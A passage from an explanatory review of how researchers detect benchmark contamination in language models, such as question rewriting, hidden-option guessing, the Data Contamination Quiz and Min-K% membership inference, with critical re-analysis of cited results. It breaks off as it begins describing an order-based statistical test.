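The hidden half can also help check future models for contamination. Both halves were processed the same way, and when the benchmark was new, nearly every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. If a later model scores much higher on the public half, its training data probably included those questions.

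### "None of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in every suitable question. They used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from the unpublished UNED entrance exams, each set in English and Spanish. The table shows percent accuracy in English.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | UNED, original | UNED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
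| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the UNED exams. The researchers take the larger drop on MMLU, which is public, as a sign of contamination. But they also expect minimal contamination of the UNED exams, which are unpublished, so those exams should have shown a much smaller drop if memorised answers were the main cause.

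GPT-3.5's 9% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that simply couldn't recall the answers would guess, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest this is because "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct. A model that has learned this will do badly on the altered questions even if it has never seen the originals.

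In the researchers' own averages, scores dropped more in translation than in each test's original language. The drop on MMLU was 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in the original English, and on the UNED exams it was 50.2% in English and 49.8% in the original Spanish. This contradicts their report of larger drops in the original language, a pattern that would fit exposure to the original wording.

Replacing the option can also change the task. For the list question, the model still only has to trace the program and see that its result is missing. But if a question asks for the best description of recursion, removing the best option may leave another that is defensible. The two models built to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were among those whose scores fell least. That suggests checking each option helps on the altered questions, but this skill does not rule out memorisation.

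### Renamed variables and new inputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked models to predict the output of 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming contest problems. They replaced all the names in each program in four ways, without changing what the program did. One way used lookalike names, which were strings of similar characters. Another used misleading names, which described the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

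| Model | Original | Neutral, such as `var1` | Lookalike | From an unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names help models retrieve memorised results. However, misleading names remove the familiar ones just as completely as lookalike names do, and they lower every model's score much less. Much of the drop with lookalike names therefore probably comes from the difficulty of telling them apart, which would also slow a human reader.

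Their next experiment is more convincing. They gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, and counted how often a model answered with the old output. GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names and 5 times with lookalike names, while Llama 4 Maverick did it 9 times and 5 times. An ordinary mistake would rarely produce the old output, especially as the researchers had excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. The paper does not give the total number of new inputs, so we cannot calculate a rate.

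A wrong answer to a new input is much weaker evidence of memorization if it does not match the old output. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that models are often right about a program for some inputs and wrong for very similar ones, so a failure on a new input may be ordinary unreliability. The effect of renaming also varies. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), renaming alone rarely reduced the number of bugs that models fixed, but models fixed fewer bugs when renaming was combined with changes to the code's structure.

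### Memorisation advantage in 19 code datasets

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive eight open code models were to rewriting on 19 datasets. They define memorisation advantage as the gap between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it has not. Since they did not know exactly what the models had seen, they estimated the gap from how abruptly performance fell as they altered the input.

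They reworded written instructions and renamed variables in code, in five steps of increasing strength, and collected several answers at each step. If mₖ is the average performance at step k, the sensitivity score for an item is the largest fall between neighbouring steps:

sensitivity = max (mₖ − mₖ₊₁).

The idea is that a memorised answer disappears suddenly when the prompt no longer matches the memorised text, while understanding declines gradually. But because the score is the largest of several falls, random variation between answers will make it positive even if rewriting has no effect.

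Most models scored below 0.4 on most of the code-writing datasets. The paper lists the APPS and CodeContests programming problems among StarCoder's training data. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, which seems to support the method, but its score on CodeContests did not stand out in the same way.

Scores were unexpectedly low on two datasets that researchers often suspect of having leaked. They were below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security fixes, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of Java bugs. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material, or that a model which has seen many copies of an item may recognise it even after small changes. They also accept that a high score may mean only that the model never learned the subject well. So the measure is better for choosing which datasets to investigate than for deciding whether they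 leaked.

### LiveCodeBench problems before and after rewriting

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, compared two models on two groups of LiveCodeBench problems from different dates. OpenAI's o1 drafted new versions of the problems with different stories, names and examples but the same underlying task. People checked that the versions were equivalent, and the researchers confirmed that solutions to the originals still passed. Each model wrote one program per problem in each of five languages. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test.

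| Model | Contest dates | Problems | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | September 2024 to January 2025 | 167 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January to April 2025 | 175 | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 167 | 34.7 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January to April 2025 | 175 | 28.5 | 30.3 |

Xue and colleagues do not report a significance test, but Claude's 12.3-point drop on the older problems is too large to attribute to chance. The standard error would be just under 6 points even if the five languages counted as a single attempt at each problem and as many results changed as the two scores allow.

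The newer problems serve as a control. Rewriting them in the same way did not lower Claude's score, so rewriting does not always make problems harder for Claude. The researchers conclude that Claude had memorised some of the older problems but not the newer ones, which appeared after January 2025, the date up to which Anthropic describes Claude's knowledge as reliable. However, Anthropic also says the training data runs to July 2025, so Claude may have trained on both groups.

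Gemini's result is harder to explain. Its stated cutoff is also January 2025, yet its score fell by 6.5 points on problems that nearly all appeared later. Its training data may have run past that date, or the rewritten problems may have been harder for it. Xue and colleagues mention that the rewritten versions may also have stricter tests, which would reject some faulty programs that passed the original ones. If harder problems or stricter tests caused Gemini's entire drop on the newer problems, only about 2 points of its 8.6-point drop on the older ones could be due to memorization.

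### Garbled questions in "Silicon Bureaucracy"

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for a rise in scores after rewriting instead of a drop. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and tested 12 models. In the baseline condition, one copy of a model passed on the full question to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. The answering copy received all the versions together.

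The researchers argue that models should not answer garbled questions better than complete ones unless the fragments trigger recall of the benchmark. Of the 12 models, 10 beat their baseline with eight garbled versions, and 8 did so with nine versions. Across all the models, the number of wrong answers that became right rose from 112 with one garbled version to 180 with nine, while the number of right answers that became wrong fell from 150 to 116.

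Nine garbled versions contain more of the original question than one, so scores should recover as the number grows, whether or not the model has memorized the question. Scores above the baseline would be more surprising if the baselines were sound, but some clearly were not. Qwen3.5-35B got only 16% right in the baseline condition, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3.5-122B got 39% in the baseline condition, 0% with three to seven garbled versions, and 54% with eight. The zeros probably mean that the model stopped giving answers the researchers could read, since even guessing would get some right.

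The paired counts also weaken the most consistent result. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its baseline in all nine noisy conditions, but in its best one only 12 answers improved while 5 got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The nine results share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would make all of them look good. A few other gains are too large to attribute to chance, including 21 improved answers against 4 worse ones for Llama 3.1 8B. But Song and colleagues did not apply the same procedure to any unpublished questions, so we can't tell whether those gains depend on earlier exposure to the questions.

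### Separating memory from difficulty

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a drop in scores after renaming indicates memorisation. It used 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system should behave. A checking program confirmed that each renamed reference solution still behaved like the original.

Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2%. The model did worse on 18 tasks and better on 2, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,500 tries. This sign test correctly ruled out luck, but it couldn't identify the cause of the drop, which was mainly the marking. In 78 of the tasks, a correct answer had to use names that the model never received. The model could guess an ordinary name such as `TypeOK`, but not the random string that replaced it. On the 90 tasks that the researchers could mark by behaviour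 alone, the score fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop included zero.

To measure the effect of memory, Bisharat and colleagues divided the tasks randomly into halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half, so that one copy had seen each task and the other had not. They then calculated

(drop on seen tasks) − (drop on unseen tasks).

When answers were marked by behaviour, renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 8.2 points on seen tasks and 4.9 on unseen ones. More than half of the drop on seen tasks therefore appeared without any memory of the task. The remaining 3.3 points had a confidence interval from −0.2 to 7.3, so even this carefully controlled experiment could not establish that memory had contributed to the drop in correct answers. Renaming lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on unseen tasks by only 1.3 points, so a researcher cannot measure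 this effect on one model and subtract it from another's drop.

To test a commercial model, a researcher can use unpublished questions instead of a copy of the model that hasn't been exposed to the published ones. Both sets of questions need to be equally hard and rewritten in the same way. If rewriting lowers the model's score by 9 points on the published questions and 5 on the unpublished ones, the estimated effect of exposure is 4 points. If each set has 200 questions and rewriting changes the result on about 20 of them, the standard error of that estimate is about 3 points, so the difference would have to exceed 6 points to be significant.

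Student scores can show whether a rewrite is faulty or harder. A researcher could give the original questions to a random half of a class and the rewritten ones to the other half. If students do 5 points worse on the rewritten version, a similar drop for a model can be explained without contamination. But people and models can find different things hard, so versions that are equally hard for students may not be equally hard for a model. Zhao and colleagues did not test people on their altered questions. Neither did Sánchez Salido and colleagues, who leave this to future work.

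A model that has seen the questions may also keep its score when they are rewritten. When Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded MMLU questions, the models did extremely well on the originals, so what they learned did not depend on one wording. In the TLA+ experiment, training on a task added 7.6 points to Qwen's score with the original names and 4.2 with new ones. If renaming the variables in a Python quiz does not lower a model's score, the model probably did not depend on those names, but it may still have learned the answers from the quiz.

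## Asking a model whether it remembers the questions

To probe a model's memory of an exam question, researchers ask it for details that someone who only knows the subject could not supply. The method requires only written replies, so researchers can use it on any commercial model, including those that do not reveal token probabilities. But language models are trained to predict text, which makes them good at guessing missing details, and a correct guess looks the same as a remembered detail.

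### Continuing half a question

The simplest probe gives the model the first part of a question and asks it to continue exactly as in the original. For the list question from the start, a researcher could name the quiz and stop partway through the program:

```
What does this program print?

letters = ["a", "b", "c"]
result = []
for x in letters:
```

The researcher then compares the reply with the rest of the question, which consists of the lines `result.insert(0, x)` and `print(result)` and the four options. A model that has never seen the question should fail to reproduce all of this, because the first half doesn't determine the second. It would probably continue with `result.append(x)`, which is far more common in loops like this. But it could easily guess `print(result)`, since the question asks what the program prints. Supplying `insert(0, x)` would be mild evidence of memory, and supplying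 all three wrong options in the right order would be much stronger evidence.

A model's failure to reproduce a question is only weak evidence that it has not seen the question. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets that were newer than the models' training data. They then asked the models to complete 100 of these texts, given 40% to 70% of each. Neither model completed more than one, even counting near-exact matches.

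Hiding a single name is an easier version of this probe. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Ranaldi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to restore hidden column names in database files. It restored 33.4% of them in an older public dataset and 13.2% in a newer one. The survey treats the difference as a sign of contamination, though the older names may also have been more predictable. If GPT-3.5 had not seen the newer files, it guessed 13.2% of their hidden names from the rest of the file.

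### Restoring a hidden wrong option

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing), a probe for multiple-choice questions. The researcher hides one wrong option, shows the model the question and the other options, and asks for the missing text. The hidden option is a wrong one because a model could work out the right one by solving the problem. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so a model that has not seen the test should rarely produce the examiner's exact words.

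The list question shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the researcher hides option B, `['a', 'a', 'a']`. Option C is `['c', 'c', 'c']`, which suggests that the missing option also repeats one letter, and "a" and "b" are the only letters left. A model that has never seen the question could therefore guess option B correctly about half the time.

Deng and colleagues tried to remove questions like this. They dropped questions whose options were only "true" and "false", mathematical symbols or other simple expressions, and questions with two very similarly worded options. These filters would remove many programming questions, because the options are often short outputs or lines of code that differ by one symbol.

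On the MMLU questions that remained, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 restored 57%. (Parts of the paper also give 57% for ChatGPT.) Llama 2 13B restored none, and Mistral 7B restored 1%. After being fine-tuned on the MMLU test itself, ChatGPT restored nearly all of the hidden options.

That last result shows that the probe responds to heavy, recent exposure, but not how a model would score without exposure, because the researchers did not try any unpublished questions. One of their successful examples asked which of four options is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The answer was China, and ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers". Most people would include drug traffickers in a list of such actors, though the researchers argue that the list of possible wrong options is very long.

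The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that misunderstands the task will score zero even if it has memorised the test. Most of the open models the researchers tried gave the correct answer to the question, whatever the instructions said. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* still used TS-Guessing, along with two methods that need token probabilities, to choose models and benchmarks that it could treat as uncontaminated.

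The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), however, estimates that only about 0.6% of MMLU overlapped with GPT-4's pretraining data, based on OpenAI's search for a sample of 1,000 questions. If GPT-4 had learned over half of the hidden options word for word, a search for copied text should have found more. But 0.6% looks low, since Xu and colleagues found 13.2% of their MMLU sample in the Pile alone. OpenAI's search may have missed many copies, and GPT-4 may have guessed many of the options.

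Newer models can guess some hidden options in unpublished questions. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used language models to write new machine learning and finance questions from textbooks. They ran TS-Guessing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed a small share of the hidden options in the new questions and a much larger share in older public tests, including the machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro.

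The researchers suggest that the older tests may have been in the training data. This is plausible, but they kept only questions with short, numerical or mathematical options, and Deng and colleagues had removed some questions of this kind as too easy to guess. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, a model can guess that the fourth is 40. Such patterns may be more common in the older tests. Gemini wrote the new questions and Claude checked them, and both were among the models tested, so the comparison is cleanest for GPT-5.4.

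### Picking the original from reworded copies

Golchin and Surdeanu's own probe, the Data Contamination Quiz, asks the model to recognise a text instead of reproducing it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four copies of each question, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the meaning.
2. The model being tested sees only the four copies, plus the option "none of these", and has to pick the original. Because no original is present, its choices show which letters it prefers.
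3. The researcher puts the original in a position that the model chose less often than chance, or fewer than 20 times in 100 questions, and asks again.
4. The researcher repeats this for every such position and takes the highest share of originals chosen as the upper estimate of contamination. A correction for how often the model chose that position in step 2 gives the lower estimate.

For the list question, the options might be these:

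| Option | First line | Name of the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What does this code print?" | `letters` |
| B (the original) | "What does this program print?" | `letters` |
| C | "What does this program output?" | `letters` |
| D | "What does this program print?" | `characters` |
| E | None of these | |

All four programs do the same thing, so knowing Python does not help. A model that has not seen the question should choose E or pick a letter at random. But a careful reader could work out that the copies came from B, because B differs from each copy in one place, while the copies differ from each other in two. The example that Golchin and Surdeanu print, about a hotel chain, contains the same clue. The original has "announced" and "investing", and one copy keeps the first word while another keeps the second.

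A model may also pick the original because it reads more naturally. Exam writers tend to use the obvious word, so a program that replaces it with a synonym must use a less obvious one.

In one experiment with news articles, GPT-4 wrongly picked option A, a reworded copy, as the original for 29 of 100 articles when the original was absent. It never picked option B in that test, but it picked B 88 times when the original was in that position.

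The quiz detected planted texts much better than the completion probe did. The models picked between 70 and 87 of the originals when all 100 texts had been in the fine-tuning data, and between 2 and 5 when none had been. When half had been planted, the quiz put the share at 47% to 49%.

Those totals were accurate partly by luck. In one of the half-planted tests, GPT-3.5 picked 48 originals. The published accuracy figures imply that these were 35 of the 50 planted texts and 13 of the 50 it had not been trained on. The 15 planted texts it missed nearly cancelled out the 13 it picked wrongly. A researcher who used the quiz to decide which questions to remove would have made 28 mistakes in 100.

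The quiz estimated that GPT-4 had seen about 56% of the HumanEval tasks, while OpenAI reported 25% from its own search. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that the quiz finds contamination that the search missed. But they had no unpublished Python tasks on which to measure how often GPT-4 would pick the original without having seen it.

### An audit of six models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, from March 2026, combined a web search, a rewording test and TS-Guessing in one audit of MMLU. The search and the probes used 513 questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. The researchers tested six models, all now outdated, and concluded that contamination is pervasive.

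The web search flagged 71 of the 513 questions (13.8%). The rates for single subjects are very rough because each subject has only nine questions. In computer security, for example, the search flagged three of the nine (33.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 70%.

The researchers also report an "estimated performance gain" of 4.0 percentage points for MMLU as a whole and 5.4 for science and technology. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines this quantity as a model's score on the whole test minus its score on the questions that a search marked as clean. The audit did not measure it that way. It multiplied a reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4:

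0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04.

This amounts to assuming that models score about 30 points higher on flagged questions than on clean ones. *BenchMarker*, using a different search, measured a gap of 10 points on MMLU, which would reduce the estimated gain from 4 points to 1.4.

For the rewording test, the researchers took about 17 other questions from each of six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The paraphrased version used different words, and the indirect version described the key terms instead of naming them. For example, an indirect question about a stack might refer to "the structure that returns its newest item first". The table shows accuracy in percent.

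| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

Accuracy in computer science fell from 67.7% to 54.1% with indirect wording. These figures match 65 and 52 correct answers out of 96, or six models answering 16 questions each. If the rewording made just three questions unanswerable, that could explain the whole 13-answer drop, because all six models could get them wrong. The researchers do not mention anyone checking the indirect versions, which GPT-4o wrote. Some drop is also likely even without memorisation, because the reader has to work out what the indirect description refers to.

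GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both did better on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, which memorisation would not explain. GPT-4o's improvement may not be real, because the researchers may have scored GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on a different number of original questions. Every other score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but those two do not. The average accuracy on the originals is also inconsistent, at 61.5% when averaged by model and 66.0% when averaged by subject, so the overall drop with indirect wording is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

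Besides hiding a wrong option, the researchers probed the model by hiding the longest important word in each question. They flagged a question if the model restored that word exactly or produced at least half of the words in the hidden option. All figures are percentages of the 513 questions.

| Model | Hidden word, exact | Option, exact | Option, at least half | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
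| GPT-4o | 62.1 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 15.0 | 37.6 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 43.5 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 13.1 | 37.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.8 | 21.4 | 42.7 | 73.7 |
| Average | 47.4 | 14.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 |

The researchers compare the hidden-word results with a baseline of almost zero, the chance of drawing the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, but language models don't guess that way. In the list question, the longest words are "program" and `letters`. Almost anyone could fill in "What does this ___ print?" with "program" or "code", and if only the first `letters` is hidden, the name still appears in the loop two lines later.

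Producing half of an option is also easy. If the hidden option is "The function returns None" and the others begin with "The function returns", a model that answers "The function returns False" has three of the four words right. Restoring an option exactly is better evidence, but the rate of exact restoration averaged 14.2%, far below the 52% and 57% that Deng and colleagues reported for older models on MMLU.

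DeepSeek-R1 never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. The researchers interpret this as "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored the ideas but not the wording. A fault in the marking seems more likely, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, and a long reply could easily contain half the words of a short option without matching it exactly. A marking fault would also explain why such a capable model got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

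Science and technology ranked first of the four subject groups in both the web search and the probes, followed by professional subjects, social sciences and humanities. The researchers see this agreement as strong evidence. But the last three groups differed by less than 3 points in the web search, so their order could be due to chance. Science questions may also come first in the probes because their options are often numbers or formulas that follow a pattern.

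The audit included no unpublished questions, and the researchers leave testing them to future work. Without that comparison, the audit cannot show how much of the 72.5% comes from memory. If models restored unpublished questions equally well, the figure would not be evidence of contamination.

### The same quiz on unpublished texts

In November 2026, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues published *Seeing Is Locating*, which added the missing comparison to the Data Contamination Quiz. They tested whether two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14, had memorised descriptions of places from a public dataset. Each description gave a place's coordinates, address and surroundings. Both models can return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply.

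The researchers took 200 published descriptions and made three copies of each, with tiny changes to the coordinates and distances. The models had to pick which of the four versions appeared word for word in a public dataset. As a matched control, the researchers made 200 unpublished descriptions by combining one place's coordinates and address with another's surroundings. They altered these in the same way and asked the same question.

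Each model received every set of four versions four times, with the unaltered text in a different position each time. The table shows how often the model picked the unaltered text, and the percentage of descriptions for which that text was the most probable option after averaging over the four positions. Guessing would give 25% in every cell.

| Model | Descriptions | Picked the unaltered text (%) | Most probable after averaging (%) |
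|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Published | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Never published | 26.0 | 47.2 |
| Jev-1.14 | Published | 28.6 | 38.5 |
| Jev-1.14 | Never published | 30.6 | 31.0 |

Luna's 26.1% is not evidence of memory, even though it is above 25%, because Luna scored 26.0% on the control texts, which it cannot have seen. The first column is not very informative for Luna in any case. Luna chose the first option in 97% of requests, whatever the text was, and a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 25%.

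After averaging over the positions to remove this habit, Luna chose the unaltered version 47.2% of the time. It did so just as often for descriptions that nobody had published, so the estimated effect of exposure is zero, give or take about 10 points. Without that comparison, the result would have been badly misleading. With 200 descriptions, the standard error around the chance level is about 3 points, so 47.2% is about seven standard errors above chance, too high to be luck. The usual correction for guessing would then suggest that Luna remembered about 30% of the dataset.

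Jev's 38.5% differs from its control by 7.5 points, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Without the control, the 38.5% would also have looked like strong evidence.

Wongso and colleagues conclude that the models relied on textual clues that both sets shared. They do not identify the clues, but one may be that the unaltered version has the most in common with the other three, as in the Python example. The control is imperfect because a model with geographic knowledge may detect that a place has been given another place's surroundings. The result shows that this kind of probe can produce a large false signal, but it does not show that models have not memorised programming quizzes, since the texts are not exam questions.

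A lecturer could build a similar control for a Python quiz by writing new questions in the same style and running the same probe on both sets. Suppose a model restores a hidden option in 40 of 100 published questions and 25 of 100 new ones. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of exposure. Its standard error is about 6.5 points, so the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant. The lecturer should turn off web search and write the new questions without help from the model being tested.

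Even a clear difference would only show that the questions were in the model's training data. A model can learn a wrong option from a page that omits the answer key, so success at TS-Guessing does not show how much the exposure raised its exam score.

### Refusals and the model's own word

A model may also refuse to answer. Golchin and Surdeanu found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 would complete a text from a public dataset when given part of it, while the November version often refused. They attribute this to new safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Such safeguards could block requests about texts the model was not trained on as well as texts it has memorized. A researcher who counts refusals as failures to recall the text could therefore wrongly conclude that the training data is less contaminated.

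Refusals can also depend on how a request is worded. In another part of their study, on bias, Wongso and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people in different places. Luna refused 10% of the time with the original wording and 61% when the researchers reversed only the rating scale. Researchers should report refusals separately and compare refusal rates on published and unpublished questions.

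Asking a model whether it has seen a test is even less reliable. Training changes a model's weights but does not give it a list of the texts it was trained on. A model asked whether it has seen MMLU may say yes because it has read many articles about MMLU, or no because its developer trained it to say that it does not know its training data. Neither reply depends on whether the questions themselves were in the data.

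A model's claim to remember a test is useful only if it can be checked, and nobody outside the company can check a plain "yes". Golchin and Surdeanu describe an earlier attempt by Sainz and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to write out the first items of named datasets. Anyone can compare the reply with the real items. But the method often failed, partly because a dataset's name gives a model little information about its items and partly because of the filters against copying.

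## Statistical detectors tested where the training data is known

A model's token probabilities can show signs of memory that its written replies do not. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so unusually high probabilities may mean that the model was trained on it. Membership inference uses such signals to decide whether a particular text was in the training data.

A detector gives each text a score. To test one, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the training data, either because the developer published that data or because they planted the texts themselves. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

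### Min-K%

One widely used detector, Min-K%, comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It looks only at the least likely tokens in a text. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. The score is

Min-K% = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

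where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text.

Suppose the line `result.insert(0, x)` in the list question is ten tokens long, including the line break and indentation. With k = 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If these are `insert` at 5% and `0` at 50%, the score is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.5)/2 = −1.84. Training on the question might raise them to 30% and 70%, for a score of −0.78. But a new question with the much more common `result.append(x)` might have 60% and 70% as its lowest probabilities, for a score of −0.43. Min-K% would then rate the unseen question as more likely to have been in the training data than the seen one.

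*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text as training data if it consists of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for how predictable each token is, but it needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide.

### Old articles against new ones

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. It has 394 articles from after the start of 2023, which could not have been in the models' training data, and 394 much older ones, which probably were. Min-K%'s average AUROC over five models was 0.72.

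But the two groups of articles also differ in age. Newer articles mention new people, events and dates, which an older model will assign a lower probability to even if it has memorised nothing. A detector can therefore do well just by distinguishing old text from new.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided this by taking the seen texts from the Pile's training portion and the unseen texts from its test portion. Min-K% had scored 0.67 on WikiMIA with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It scored only 0.51 on the Pile's Wikipedia articles with a version of that model trained on deduplicated data.

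Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new detector on it and also on the test set that Duan and colleagues built. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% has average AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

A lecturer could make the same mistake by comparing old online quiz questions with newly written ones. If the new questions use recent Python features, a model may give them lower probabilities for that reason alone.

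### Membership inference on large pretraining sets

Duan and colleagues tested five detectors on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The detectors' AUROC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub. The researchers attribute this mainly to two causes. Developers train a model on so much text, usually only once, that it retains little of any one document. Unseen documents also share many phrases with seen ones, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

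These detectors are simple, so a stronger one might have succeeded. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one called LiRA. It compares the target model with many reference models, some trained with a given text and some without it, to see which group the target resembles more closely. The researchers trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack and one training pass over each text, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and was 0.55 for the largest model.

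Texts were easier to detect when the model was trained on them twice or late in training. When a 44-million-parameter model was trained twice on half as much text, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Few outsiders could afford to use this method on a large commercial model, and the simpler detectors are unlikely to do better under the same conditions.

Exposure to test items is easier to detect when it is concentrated and comes late in training. Shi and colleagues planted 200 items from each of several question-answering and other datasets in 27 million tokens of text, kept 200 others out, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.86, and 0.80 on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA. With a tenth of the learning rate, the CommonsenseQA figure fell to 0.59. Late, concentrated exposure also tends to raise test scores the most, so detectors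 are most likely to miss the leaks that raise scores least, though they can still miss one that adds several points.

### Why short programming questions are hard

For a question of about 100 tokens, Min-K% with k = 20 uses only about 20 tokens, so one odd variable name can change the score noticeably. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved with longer texts. Duan and colleagues got weak results even with samples from documents of more than 100 words, which are longer than many quiz questions.

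A model can also predict much of a programming question without having memorized it. "What does this program print?" is a stock phrase, Python's syntax determines much of the punctuation, and the options repeat words from the stem. Almost all the evidence of memorization therefore has to come from the few unpredictable tokens, such as `insert`.

Near-duplicates also make detection harder. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word runs in unseen texts also appeared in the training data. The share averaged 32.5% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for GitHub. A model may therefore have seen most of a program in pieces without having seen the whole program.

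The detectors did best on GitHub code, with AUROCs of up to 0.72. One possible reason is that the researchers had removed test documents that overlapped too much with the training set. For code, this could leave mostly unusual files, to which any model would assign a lower probability.

The detectors made the opposite error when Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in seen texts. They classified the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. If a model trained on the list question with a variable named `items`, a detector given the same question with the variable named `letters` could easily miss that the model had seen it.

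### The order test

A published test usually has a fixed order. A model that trained on the whole file may have learned which question follows which, and so give the published order a higher probability than other orders. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

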